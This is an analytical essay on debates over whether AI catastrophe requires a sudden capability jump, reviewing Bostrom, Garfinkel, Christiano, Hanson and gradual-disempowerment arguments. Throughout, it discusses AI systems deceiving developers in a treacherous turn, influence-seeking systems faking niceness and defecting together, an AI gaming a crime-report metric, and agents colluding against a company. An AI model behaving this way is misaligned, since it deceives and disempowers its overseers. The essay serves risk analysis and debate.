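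An AI gains a decisive strategic advantage only if it is far more powerful than every other AI. If many projects improve along the same smooth curve, the best system at any moment has close competitors. A jump in capability puts one system well ahead before the others can respond. AI Impacts had written in 2018 that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity.

A fast but continuous takeoff could also produce the advantage, but only if a project gains a lead and keeps it. If capability doubles every week, an ordinary six-month lead becomes overwhelming, even without a discontinuity. In *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (2020), Sammy Martin argues that a discontinuity makes a single dominant system almost certain, whereas continuous progress requires a specific reason for a gap, such as a very large research program. "Almost certain" is too strong, since a jump that came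 from a published idea would lift several laboratories at once. His example of a gap, taken from Daniel Kokotajlo, is also shaky, because Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument behind it.

A commenter on Martin's essay described a simpler possibility, in which a laboratory with a promising new AI might use it for its own research before selling anything, because its programmers already know that work and don't have to design or market a product. Progress could then be smooth inside the laboratory but look like a jump to everyone outside.

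Engineers make most technologies safe by watching them fail, fixing them and trying again. This can't work if the first badly misaligned system is already too strong to correct. But if abilities grow smoothly, weaker systems with the same fault will come first and do damage that people survive.

The number of attempts people get to fix a fault depends on how fast AI progresses as well as how smoothly. Suppose a fault first appears in systems one sixteenth as capable as those that could do irreparable harm, which leaves four doublings of capability. Suppose also that developers need three months to diagnose the fault, change the training and test the result.

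| Capability doubles every | Time between first warning and danger | Complete attempts at a fix |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 32 months | 10 |
| month | 4 months | 1 |
| week | 4 weeks | 0 |

None of these curves contains a jump, but with weekly doublings the developers are no better off than if there had been one. Extreme speed can therefore replace a jump as a premise in Bostrom's argument.

Martin points out an important exception when AI systems, rather than people, do the correcting. Some safety plans use weaker AI systems to supervise slightly stronger ones, which then supervise the next. These plans depend more on capability rising in small steps than on the rise taking months, because the supervisors can work as fast as the systems they supervise. They might succeed in a very fast takeoff if it was continuous, but a sudden jump in capability would leave the supervisor too far behind.

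People also have to use the time that a slow takeoff gives them. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary imagined years or decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning AI research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help with alignment. The commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but increasingly less confident about faster ones.

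The treacherous turn requires an AI to deceive its makers successfully the first time it really matters. With gradual progress, less capable systems would probably first fail to hide their goals or get caught trying to deceive people. A summary of Adamczewski's post in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, gives this as the reason the turn needs a discontinuity, which would skip these early failures.

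Rapid but continuous progress supports the argument less well than a sudden jump would, because AI systems would still pass through a stage of clumsy deception, even if developers had little time to react to it. But a treacherous turn could happen without a jump if AI systems learned to judge whether a deception would succeed before they learned to lie well. As Yudkowsky argued, an AI may wait until it can hide everything, and it would then give no warning however slowly its abilities grew. The treacherous turn therefore depends less on a discontinuity than Adamczewski's analysis suggests.

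Bostrom's argument was tidy because one assumption, a sudden jump in AI capability, took the place of several. Anyone who makes the argument without the jump has to defend separate assumptions about speed, secrecy and what AI systems know about themselves, and any of these could be false.

Adamczewski found that newer arguments had dropped one or more of the book's three features. Christiano and Grace kept the alignment problem but not the jump. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values, none of which requires an alignment failure. He thought the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and that the harms unrelated to alignment would rarely be existential. He asked people who worked on AI risk to say which argument actually motivated them, because the answer affects which work is worth doing.

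Readers thought Adamczewski's division between old and new arguments was too neat. One noted that an early worry, whether an AI would keep its values as it modified itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth. Arms races are a more recent worry, but they depend on people expecting sudden growth to reward whoever moves first. Another reader said Adamczewski had left out people who think sudden growth is unlikely but worth preparing for. This is a good point. If sudden growth has a 10% chance and would end in catastrophe half the time, the resulting risk is 5%. That is too low to support the book's conclusion that catastrophe is likely, but easily high enough to justify a lot of work.

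### A brain in a box

Garfinkel (2018) had raised similar doubts the year before in a London talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* The talk described a standard disaster story in which one system's abilities leap far beyond everyone else's, researchers give it a simple goal, and it pursues the goal in a way they never intended. In the usual example, a factory owner tells an AI to maximize paperclip production, and it takes over the world's resources to make paperclips.

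Garfinkel complained that people were basing large decisions on very little writing. The published case consisted mostly of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and it relied on toy examples and abstract terms such as "optimization power". Hardly any skeptical experts had gone through it point by point. He also warned of "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons keep changing.

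Garfinkel went through the case himself in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The interview came out in July 2020, but he wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, an online question session, that he had recorded it about a year earlier, so it dates from around the time of Adamczewski's post. The two men had worked at the same institute, so their agreement isn't strong independent evidence.

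In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel mainly criticized a scenario he called the "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI consists for years of narrow systems that don't change the world very much. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has a machine with abilities close to a human's. Garfinkel thought many people took this for granted and argued only about what would happen next, when the machine might quickly become far more intelligent.

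In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, Garfinkel (2020) gave the two stages separate names. *Sudden emergence* is a jump from fairly unimportant AI systems to AGI, and *explosive aftermath* is a sudden transformation of AI's abilities once AGI exists. Either can happen without the other, but according to the wiki entry *Sudden emergence*, people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave it unclear which they mean.

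| | Ordinary progress after AGI | Explosive aftermath |
|---|---|---|
| **Gradual emergence** | AI changes the world step by step throughout | Progress explodes in a world that AI has already changed |
| **Sudden emergence** | A human-like machine appears in a familiar world and improves slowly | A human-like machine appears in a familiar world and soon far surpasses everyone |

Good's argument about machines that design better machines supports explosive progress after AGI emerges. It gives no reason to expect AGI to emerge suddenly, because it begins with a machine that already beats people at everything. But the arguments about trial and error and the treacherous turn depend mainly on how AGI emerges. If it emerges gradually, developers will have had long experience with systems almost as capable, including any that lie badly, before an explosion begins. An explosion could still give one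 project a decisive strategic advantage by turning a small lead into an enormous one, even if every project had reached AGI gradually.

Garfinkel recalled nothing in *Superintelligence* that compared sudden with gradual emergence or argued that emergence would be sudden. He was slightly unfair to Bostrom, who does suggest that human-level AI might need only one more insight. That is an argument for sudden emergence, though it is short compared with Bostrom's discussion of what would happen afterward.

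Garfinkel's alternative was a smooth expansion, in which AI systems learn each year to do some tasks that only people could do before, and individual systems gradually become more general and more independent. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already does most things far better, and many other very capable systems exist alongside it. He considered Drexler's specialized services another possibility, and thought that perhaps the most likely outcome was a messy mixture that was hard to describe.

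Howie Lempel, the interviewer, asked whether narrow AI might become very good at programming AI and so leap to AGI. Garfinkel answered that applied science involves many different tasks. Making better computer chips, for example, includes designing chips, planning factories and finding materials. Machines would take over these tasks at different times, so science wouldn't go from human to automated in a single year.

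Lempel also suggested that the important moment might come when one AI contributed more to AI progress than all the others combined. Garfinkel replied that a world with such an AI must already have had a jump. This is a good answer to anyone who uses Bostrom's crossover to explain why one project would get ahead, because a single system can do most of the world's AI research only if it is already far ahead. The crossover may increase that lead but can't have created it.

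The interview with Lempel and colleagues also covers why some people expect a brain in a box. Garfinkel wanted a much more careful comparison between AI development and human evolution than anyone had written, and said this was most likely to change his mind. He didn't understand why Yudkowsky expected one insight to be enough, when AI seemed to advance through many small improvements and faster computers.

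Another argument was based on computing power. If computing power mainly drives AI, and the human brain uses little more of it than the largest AI systems of the day, then AI that can do everything people do must be close. Since AI in 2019 was far from that, it would have to improve abruptly. Garfinkel found some of these steps "wonky", but he accepted the general connection between an early arrival and a jump. He said that if human labor became irrelevant within ten years, something "pretty jumpy" must have happened.

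That inference looks weaker now, because AI capabilities can improve a great deal in a few years without a sudden jump. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In between, people used a long series of steadily better models. Someone who ruled out sudden emergence in 2019 would have been right about those years but wrong to conclude that there was plenty of time.

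Garfinkel put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic arguments below 10%. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that progress would someday speed up as radically as it has over the past few centuries. If it did, he put the chance of the speedup taking two years or less below 5%. He said he didn't really know where these numbers came from. He also said people had criticized him for giving little weight to arguments that nobody had written up in detail. They had a point, because publication is weak evidence that an argument is true, but it is difficult to find the mistake in an argument that exists only in conversation.

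### What gradual progress would make easier

Garfinkel thought gradual progress would help people prepare because it is easier to foresee. People can be confident that computers won't be 10,000 times faster tomorrow, for example, but they can't predict the day on which a mathematician will find a new proof. He admitted that foresight doesn't guarantee action, as climate change shows, but thought people are much better off knowing how the climate will change than waking up one day to find it completely different.

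Gradual progress should also produce small failures before large ones. Garfinkel's example was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be holding the object. He argued that if training tends to produce deception, developers with millions of AI systems in use should notice it long before any one system can destroy the world.

Lempel objected that an AI might not lie until it was confident of getting away with it. Garfinkel answered that even if each lie succeeds 90% of the time, some will come to light when there are many systems. If the lies are independent, the chance that all 50 of 50 lies go undetected is about 0.5%, which supports Garfinkel's point. But that chance rises to about 60% if each lie succeeds 99% of the time, and the lies may not be independent, because copies of one model may all succeed or fail together.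 Garfinkel added that children lie constantly even though adults often catch them, and that an AI would probably need practice to become good at lying. This is plausible for a system that learns to lie by trying, but less convincing for one that has read about many lies and how people discovered them.

Garfinkel also expected people to have better tools by then, including AI systems that could study other AI systems and expose their faults, an idea he credited to Drexler. He put less trust in a balance of power between AIs. In the question session, he wrote that an endangered gorilla population shouldn't count on warring human communities to balance each other out, so most of the systems in a divided world would still have to be safe.

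All of this depends on people responding to the warnings. Garfinkel hoped they would stop building systems that kept failing in alarming ways. Some warnings have since come, such as the OpenAI agents that acted together against another company, but developers have continued to build more capable agents.

If AI progresses gradually, it could be enormously important without giving anyone at the start much influence over how it turns out. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel asked what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization turn out better today. He couldn't think of much, although industrialization changed nearly everything. A reader asked in the question session whether this comparison would fail if the first AGI became more powerful than the rest of the world, since anybody who shaped that system would shape the future. Garfinkel agreed that a sudden and centralized takeoff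 could be different. Expecting a sudden jump in AI capability therefore made AI seem more dangerous and early work on it seem more valuable, so people who stop expecting the jump have to reconsider both.

### From possible minds to probable ones

Bostrom's argument also depends on two claims about goals. He held that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal (the *orthogonality thesis*), and that the same means are useful for very different final goals (the *instrumental convergence thesis*). Garfinkel mostly accepted the orthogonality thesis and thought it was a good answer to people who say that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to turn everyone into paperclips. But the thesis is about which minds are possible, and he thought people had used it to support conclusions about which minds developers are likely to build.

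Garfinkel objected in particular to the idea that alignment researchers face a deadline. On this view, AI becomes steadily more capable whatever anyone does, and researchers must work out how to give it the right goals before it becomes too powerful. Garfinkel replied that goals and abilities usually develop together. Suppose a company trains a robot to clean houses and rewards it only for removing dust. The robot will throw out dusty valuables and rip open cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would sell such a robot, and its developers would notice the problem long before it was capable of taking over the world. To get a useful robot, they first have to find a way to teach it what people want, which means making progress on alignment.

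This works well when bad behavior is obvious. Garfinkel admitted that it works less well for an AI that plans cities, whose bad decisions may look sensible for years. Alignment methods might then be good enough to make people want to use the system but not good enough to make it safe, a situation he called an "unhappy valley". The commercial incentive to improve alignment ends when customers are satisfied, which may be well before the system is safe.

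One reader in the question session doubted that goals and abilities are so closely connected, citing GPT-3, which seemed to have acquired its abilities separately from any goal people wanted it to pursue. Garfinkel answered that training had given GPT-3 a goal of sorts, to produce text that wouldn't look surprising on the internet, and the ability to do so. He added that getting it to write excellent novels would mean changing both. But developers now give a model most of its knowledge first and shape much of its behavior afterward. In 2018 Garfinkel had criticized the classic stories for assuming roughly this order, which was then the reverse of normal practice in machine learning.

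The same reader argued that a close connection could even be bad news. Developers might know which goals they wanted an AI to have but be able to build capable systems only with other goals. The deadline would then return, because everyone would have to refrain from building what they knew how to build. Garfinkel granted the point but wasn't very worried by it, since no sane person would want to release a system that was obviously going to kill them. He could imagine a state building one as a doomsday weapon, or a group wanting to destroy the world, but he considered both unlikely. His answer is convincing when the danger is obvious, but it doesn't cover the unhappy valley, where sane people think the system is fine.

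Instrumental convergence suggests a simple argument for catastrophe. Most possible goals, pursued effectively enough, would lead an AI to seize resources and resist control. Developers will eventually build AI that pursues goals very effectively, so they will probably build one that does these things. Garfinkel objected that counting possibilities is a bad way to predict what engineers will make. An airplane with ten windows has 1,024 combinations of open and closed windows, and at least one window is open in 1,023 of them. Yet airplanes fly with their windows closed, because their makers don't choose at random. Predicting an AI's goals requires looking at what the training process tends to produce.

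He gave two reasons to expect AI development to produce systems fairly close to what developers intend. Developers get feedback as they go, and small changes to a neural network usually cause small changes in its behavior. An AI that kills people for their atoms would be very far from what anyone was trying to build.

The airplane comparison has an important weakness because anybody can see whether a window is open, while developers can't directly observe a system's goals. They can observe its behavior in training, but several goals may produce the same behavior until circumstances change. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, had begun to describe a version of this problem called *mesa-optimization*, in which training produces a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Their main analogy was human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on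 their genes, but people ended up wanting other things, and many use birth control.

Garfinkel said in the interview with Lempel and colleagues that he didn't fully understand this argument. He suggested that longer training in more varied conditions might remove the mismatch. A chimpanzee can't have the goal of passing on its genes because it has no idea what genes are, but a more sophisticated system could represent the intended goal and might eventually adopt it. It might also, as at the start of a treacherous turn, represent the intended goal but pursue it only to avoid correction.

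Garfinkel's final answer was again that if the problem is real, people should see mild cases before catastrophic ones. He acknowledged that much depended on this and that all his reassurances would weaken as progress became more discontinuous. His case for optimism therefore depends on smooth progress almost as heavily as Bostrom's case for catastrophe depends on a jump. As the calculation about attempts at a fix shows, it also depends on progress being slow enough for people to learn from the mild cases.

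He left open whether Bostrom was right about the danger. He compared himself to a reader who finds a doubtful assumption and some missing steps in a mathematical proof. The theorem may still be true and the proof may be fixable, but nobody should treat the theorem as settled until someone fixes the proof.

### Replies

*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* introduces 80 minutes of video that Søren Elverlin recorded in response. Elverlin said that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticized don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He also thought an interview was a poor format for this kind of criticism, because a speaker can't qualify every sentence carefully or point to the exact passage he has in mind. Lempel replied that Garfinkel had written versions of some of the arguments. Elverlin said that he had seen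 these documents and dismissed them early on, and that this might have been a mistake.

Elverlin's complaint matters to anyone who wants to know whether the book is right, since refuting a popular version of an argument does not refute the careful version. It matters less for Garfinkel's other purpose, which was to examine the reasoning that had persuaded people to change careers, wherever they had picked it up. Elverlin also found a weakness in the interview. When Lempel asked about AI that programs AI, Garfinkel gave a broad answer about automating science. Chip factories take years to build, but much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers, so it could be automated much more abruptly than science as a whole. Lempel agreed that he should have pressed the point.

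Martin had already responded in 2020 to the broader charge that believers in AI risk had quietly replaced one argument with another. The philosopher Will MacAskill had said on the same podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer pushed Bostrom's arguments. If the new arguments shared only their conclusion with the old ones, the change would be the kind of drift Garfinkel had warned about.

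Martin answered that proponents of the old and new accounts share the core belief that an AI better than people at every relevant skill would improve very quickly if it appeared in a world without other advanced AI. They disagree about what happens before such an AI exists. To show this, Martin added a second curve to the takeoff graph from *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's curve rises steadily until AI reaches human level and then bends sharply upward. Martin's speeds up before that point, because AI that is somewhat good at AI research already helps a little. The two climb at similar rates once AI is superhuman, but Martin's gets there sooner. If the problem is equally hard in both cases, a gradual takeoff may therefore mean that superintelligence arrives earlier.

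In Garfinkel's terms, both accounts include an explosive aftermath, but the newer one gives up sudden emergence. This answers the charge of drift well, because people who drop one premise and keep another haven't simply invented a new reason for an old belief. But it doesn't restore Bostrom's conclusion, because the parts of the argument that rule out trial and error and make deception hard to notice depended mostly on sudden emergence. The premise they kept is also less secure than Martin suggests. He quotes Christiano on a rough consensus among people who work on alignment, but Garfinkel gave a radical acceleration only somewhat better than a one-in-three chance, and a true explosion is harder to get in Toby Ord's later models.

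Martin thought the remaining disagreement was about whether intelligence has a threshold, and suggested listing the abilities that AI still lacked. He borrowed a list from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which included humanlike understanding of language, learning that builds on itself, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking. If an AI with three of these abilities is nearly as useful as an AI with all four, progress should look continuous. If an AI with only three is nearly useless, gaining the fourth will cause a jump. Language understanding, at least, improved gradually, and companies found customers for models that were still bad at planning. This favors the continuous view, although it doesn't show what will happen when AI gains the last missing ability.

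Wei Dai, a longtime writer on LessWrong, objected to one of Garfinkel's slides, which seemed to imply that nobody had noticed important problems with the classic arguments until recently. Dai said in the question session that people on LessWrong had noticed many of them, and linked to four of his own posts and comments as examples. Garfinkel said he hadn't meant to deny this, and named Hanson and Grace as earlier critics. He added that Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds had been very influential, but that he saw no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s.

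Dai was right about the history, which makes the episode more troubling. Critics had pointed out the faults in public, yet many readers had remained convinced. If only new evidence had revealed the faults, people could hardly have been expected to see them sooner. The faults also don't settle whether AI is dangerous. Dai himself was pessimistic about AI, but mostly for reasons that the classic arguments didn't capture, so their failure did little to reassure him.

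Philosophers have since continued the discussion in academic journals. In a reply to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argue that deterring AI systems from attacking people requires the two sides to have roughly comparable power, and that this condition starts to fail when one side is superintelligent. They compare AI with people, whereas Adamczewski, in his analysis of decisive strategic advantage, compares the leading AI with its nearest rival. AI systems could pull far ahead of people even if none ever pulled far ahead of the others, so deterrence could fail without a jump in capabilities. But an inability to deter AI is dangerous only if AI has some reason to attack, which depends on what goals training produces.

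The three philosophers also consider failures of alignment over thousands of years. Garfinkel had discussed a similar timescale in 2018, when an audience member suggested that AI differed from the steam engine because it solves problems. He answered that people might keep handing over responsibility to machines until they could no longer take it back, which he found fairly plausible in the very long run. But if the handover took a thousand years, he wasn't optimistic that anyone working today could do much to influence it.

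## Arguments for catastrophe without a sudden jump

Garfinkel imagined people handing responsibility to machines over a thousand years. Paul Christiano had described a much quicker handover in August 2014, a month after Bostrom's book came out in Britain. Christiano and Katja Grace both argued that AI progress would be continuous, but neither concluded that this made AI safe.

### Growth, wages and values

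In *Three impacts of machine intelligence*, Christiano (2014) put the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime at more than one in five and predicted three main effects. Growth would speed up at least tenfold, so four years might bring more change than the previous 200. Wages would fall, probably very far. Human values would no longer be the only ones shaping the future.

Christiano's case for fast growth was a version of Good's feedback loop, in which each improvement takes half as long as the last. He thought reality would be messier, but expected the acceleration to continue until AI was far beyond human level. He noted that growth had sped up before. Ten thousand years ago a doubling took more than 1,500 years, in the seventeenth century about 150, and in the twentieth about 15.

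On wages, he compared people to horses, which were useful alongside carriages until engines replaced them. He expected most people to stop working and hoped they would stay fairly rich, mainly because some of them would own the machines. He considered the first two effects likely and good on balance.

Christiano felt most strongly about the effect on values, which he considered more speculative and probably bad. People are almost the only force that pushes the future in a chosen direction. A company such as PepsiCo consists of people working for other people, so it can't pursue a mission that no human cares about, but a fully automated PepsiCo might. Christiano asked readers to picture 7 billion people trying to manage the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, or a thousand each, and then 70 trillion. He expected the systems that people left alone to outnumber and outperform the ones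 they watched closely. He also doubted that most people would care enough to prevent this, especially if machines argued persuasively that they deserved moral standing.

Christiano wrote, "None of these changes are likely to occur in discrete jumps." So at least one prominent advocate of the gradual argument held it from the start, rather than adopting it as a fallback after critics had attacked Bostrom's argument. He traced most of its parts to Robin Hanson, Carl Shulman and older writers.

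### Getting what people can measure

In March 2019 Christiano gave a fuller account in *What failure looks like*. He thought catastrophe probably wouldn't come from one AI that surprised its makers and quickly gained a decisive advantage, and he described two other ways people could lose control. He set both in a world that otherwise went on much as usual, because he wanted readers to separate doubts about a fast takeoff from doubts about whether there was any risk.

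The first way starts with trial and error, which works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test a thousand messages and learn which one persuades Bob to vote for Alice. It can't use such tests to learn whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between these two kinds of goal because it can try enormous numbers of strategies.

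One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city lets an AI run its police and judges the AI by how many burglaries people report each month. The AI can lower that number by preventing burglaries or by getting victims to report a smaller share of them.

| What the AI does | Burglaries | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
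| Sends patrols to the right streets | 800 | 60% | 480 |
| Makes the complaint form longer | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Discourages complaints and spreads reassuring news | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |

The patrols help everybody. But burglars are hard to catch, and before long the easiest way to improve the figure is to make reporting unpleasant. By the last row, reports have fallen by three quarters and burglaries have risen by half, although the AI hasn't disobeyed anyone or tried to seize power.

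The council could respond by asking residents whether they feel safe, but this would reward the AI for hiding its failures from them. Christiano expected people to keep up for a while by improving their measures and banning particular abuses. Eventually, he thought, the job of correcting the AI would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would hand that to AI as well, with another measurable target. Companies, investment advisers and legislatures would gradually go wrong in the same way. In this scenario, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper," there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

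Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson report an objection from Garfinkel in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). Since the Industrial Revolution, people have relied on more and more measures that can be gamed and pursued them harder and harder, yet life has kept getting better. This history is good evidence about what happens when the people who check a measure are about as clever as the people who game it, but it is weak evidence about Christiano's prediction, which depends on the checkers falling behind.

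### Influence-seekers and correlated failure

The second way people could lose control begins in training. Developers keep the systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence for its own sake will score well because doing the job is a good way to get more influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, but training in small steps might settle it into roughly the right behavior before it was clever enough to fake it. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

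Such systems would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to AI that seems nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. If people build other AI systems to catch AI that only seems nice, those systems face the same pressure.

In Christiano's scenario, the influence-seekers would at first sell useful services and give sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company runs off with the money. Christiano feared reaching a point where people could no longer recover from what he called a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together.

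Automated systems are much more likely to all fail at once if their failures are correlated. Suppose ten systems run a country's essential services, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given crisis. The chance that all ten fail is one in a hundred billion billion if the failures are independent, but 1% if the same condition triggers them all. Influence-seekers would share such a condition, because each benefits from turning on people when people have become too weak to respond. Christiano expected this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. It might also happen quietly, with generals giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

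This is a treacherous turn by many systems at once, and the collapse is sudden even though AI progress was smooth. The scenario doesn't require a unitary agent, since Christiano wrote that the danger is the same whether the reasoning takes place in one computer or across "a whole economy of interacting agents." He granted that a design like Drexler's, in which people build a system from parts they understand, might make influence-seeking less likely to emerge.

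### Comparing AIs with people

Christiano's scenario requires only that AI systems together become far stronger than people, whereas Bostrom's requires the leading AI to be far stronger than its rivals. Suppose twenty AI systems each control 4.5% of the world's resources and people control the remaining 10%. None of the twenty could defeat the other nineteen, but people have lost most of their say in what happens. Short lags between AI companies are therefore evidence against a single dominant project but not against this kind of catastrophe, and they may even make it worse by spreading AI through the economy faster.

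However, Christiano's argument requires most of the systems to go wrong, rather than just one as in Bostrom's. If ten of the twenty systems served people faithfully, people would in effect control 55% of the world's resources. The argument therefore relies heavily on many systems sharing the same faults, and on nobody correcting those faults while the systems are still weak.

Tom Adamczewski asked in 2019 why people wouldn't make corrections, since gradual progress should give developers time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, Hanson predicted that people would see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and he doubted that they needed to coordinate anything big in advance.

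Rohin Shah wasn't satisfied with that answer. He thought people might see the fault and still find it hard to fix, while the system could be "aligned enough" to be worth using. The city in the example might know about the complaint form and keep the AI anyway, because its patrols still catch more burglars than the old ones did. Every improvement would then make the city more dependent on a system with a known fault.

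Shah nonetheless expected people to cope. He admitted that this expectation rested mostly on a general faith in humanity, and that nobody had a good detailed account of why the problem wouldn't arise or how people would fix it. Although Adamczewski had shown that gradual progress gives people chances to correct AI, and Shah had shown why they might not take those chances, the exchange seems to have ended without such an account.

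### The twelve-year-old monarch

In April 2019, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argued that a faulty system's benefits would probably always exceed its costs, so it would be worth keeping. He treated Christiano's story as a case of the principal-agent problem from economics. A principal hires an agent but can't see everything the agent knows and does, so the agent can take more than the minimum it would have worked for. Economists call this excess an agency rent.

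Hanson found it plausible that such losses grow in proportion to the work. If an AI manager earns its client $100 and wastes or keeps $10, one that earns $1,000 would waste or keep about $100, and the client's gain would rise from $90 to $900. For AI to leave people worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the earnings, and Hanson knew of nothing in a very large economics literature that predicted this. Economists had found that agents are harder to manage when they can hide their actions, when results are noisy, and when agents can easily coordinate with one another. They hadn't found that smarter agents are harder to manage, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses.

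Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. It isn't obvious that the child does worse with cleverer advisers, and Hanson suspected the child does better. He thought people who expected AI to be radically different had to explain why.

This argument depends heavily on the phrase "all else equal." Hidden actions and easy coordination are both on Hanson's list, and both problems seem likely to get worse when the agents are thousands of copies of one model working too fast for anybody to follow. The young monarch also has some protection that people might lack, because the kingdom is full of other adults who are as clever as the advisers and can expose them.

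Stuart Armstrong made a related point that May in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*. Hanson's models assume that institutions can detect and punish an agent who cheats, and Armstrong thought people couldn't count on this with powerful AI. Carlier and Davidson thought the assumption mattered less, because people who couldn't enforce agreements with AI would soon notice and stop using it. A reader shared Shah's worry that people might keep using AI if the losses were small and the benefits large.

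Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether his story implied enormous agency rents. He said no, and that he expected AI systems to earn ordinary rents and get rich on them, which would give humanity a competitor for the first time. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries end up in conflict. He thought people would lose their share of influence over the future even as their wealth grew.

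AI systems could come to hold most of the world's wealth without a sudden jump. Suppose people start with 99% of the wealth and AI systems with 1%. People's wealth grows 3% a year, while the AI systems reinvest their earnings and grow 30% a year. After about 20 years, the AI systems would hold more than half of the total.

| Year | People's wealth | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
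| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 91% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 48% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 8% |

After thirty years, people are 2.4 times as rich and own a twelfth of the world's wealth. No individual client has made a bad bargain. The harm comes later, from what the AI systems do with their own wealth. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an agent who spends honestly earned wages on a gun and shoots the employer. No measure of agency rents would capture that harm.

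This clarification brought Christiano close to the worry that AI systems might save until they owned most capital, a worry Hanson had called well known and set aside. It also shifted the question to whether AI could earn and keep rents. Hanson and Christiano agreed that if it could not, most of the wealth would go to the owners. Carlier and Davidson thought that difficult, opaque tasks would raise the rents and that competition between easily copied AI systems would lower them.

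They concluded that the existing literature was little help to either side. Despite a long search, they had found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Garfinkel said their conclusion had mostly persuaded him. Hanson replied that his claim had been about the burden of proof, and that anyone can object to any theory on the grounds that its results depend on its assumptions. He was right that this objection applies to any theory. But if economists have hardly studied agents who reason better than their principals, it isn't surprising that they haven't found disasters in such cases.

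Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies it to language-model agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and cites recent evidence that some do. This evidence supports Christiano's assumption that the interests of people and AI will diverge, but it doesn't show how much wealth or influence AI could gain as a result.

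### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent version of the argument. It goes further than Christiano by arguing that people could permanently lose control even if developers knew how to make each AI system do what they intended.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because these systems need people. Voters and customers have some deliberate control, but Kulveit and colleagues think the less visible control that comes from being needed matters more. They think people overlook this control because they have never lived without it. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

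The state is the clearest example of how catastrophe could come without a sudden jump. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that live on taxes, and AI could put every government in the same position. Suppose one government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and another gets 5%, with most of the rest coming from AI companies. A policy that halves everyone's wages costs the first government 40% of its revenue and the second 2.5%. The second can also automate its police and army, so it no longer has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd.

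Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it had no living followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to protect people from another may just move the problem from one system to the other. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people come to depend on the state just when it has stopped depending on them. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising.

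In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that "gradual" is as misleading here as "slow" is in "slow takeoff", since the process might take only a few years. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests an early stage in which people compete with teams of humans and AI, before they compete with independent AI agents. If the human members of those teams let AI make value judgments for them, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

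Davidson, who had defended Christiano against Hanson, found this less convincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) he argued that the plausible versions either need misaligned AI after all or leave some people in power. Wages may disappear, but people own the capital, and they can have AI invest it and can tax whatever AI earns. Many people might lose their influence this way, but he couldn't see how the few dozen who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs, provided they had truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them. He guessed that a scenario in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also thought people could deal with the problem better once it began to appear, with AI to help them.

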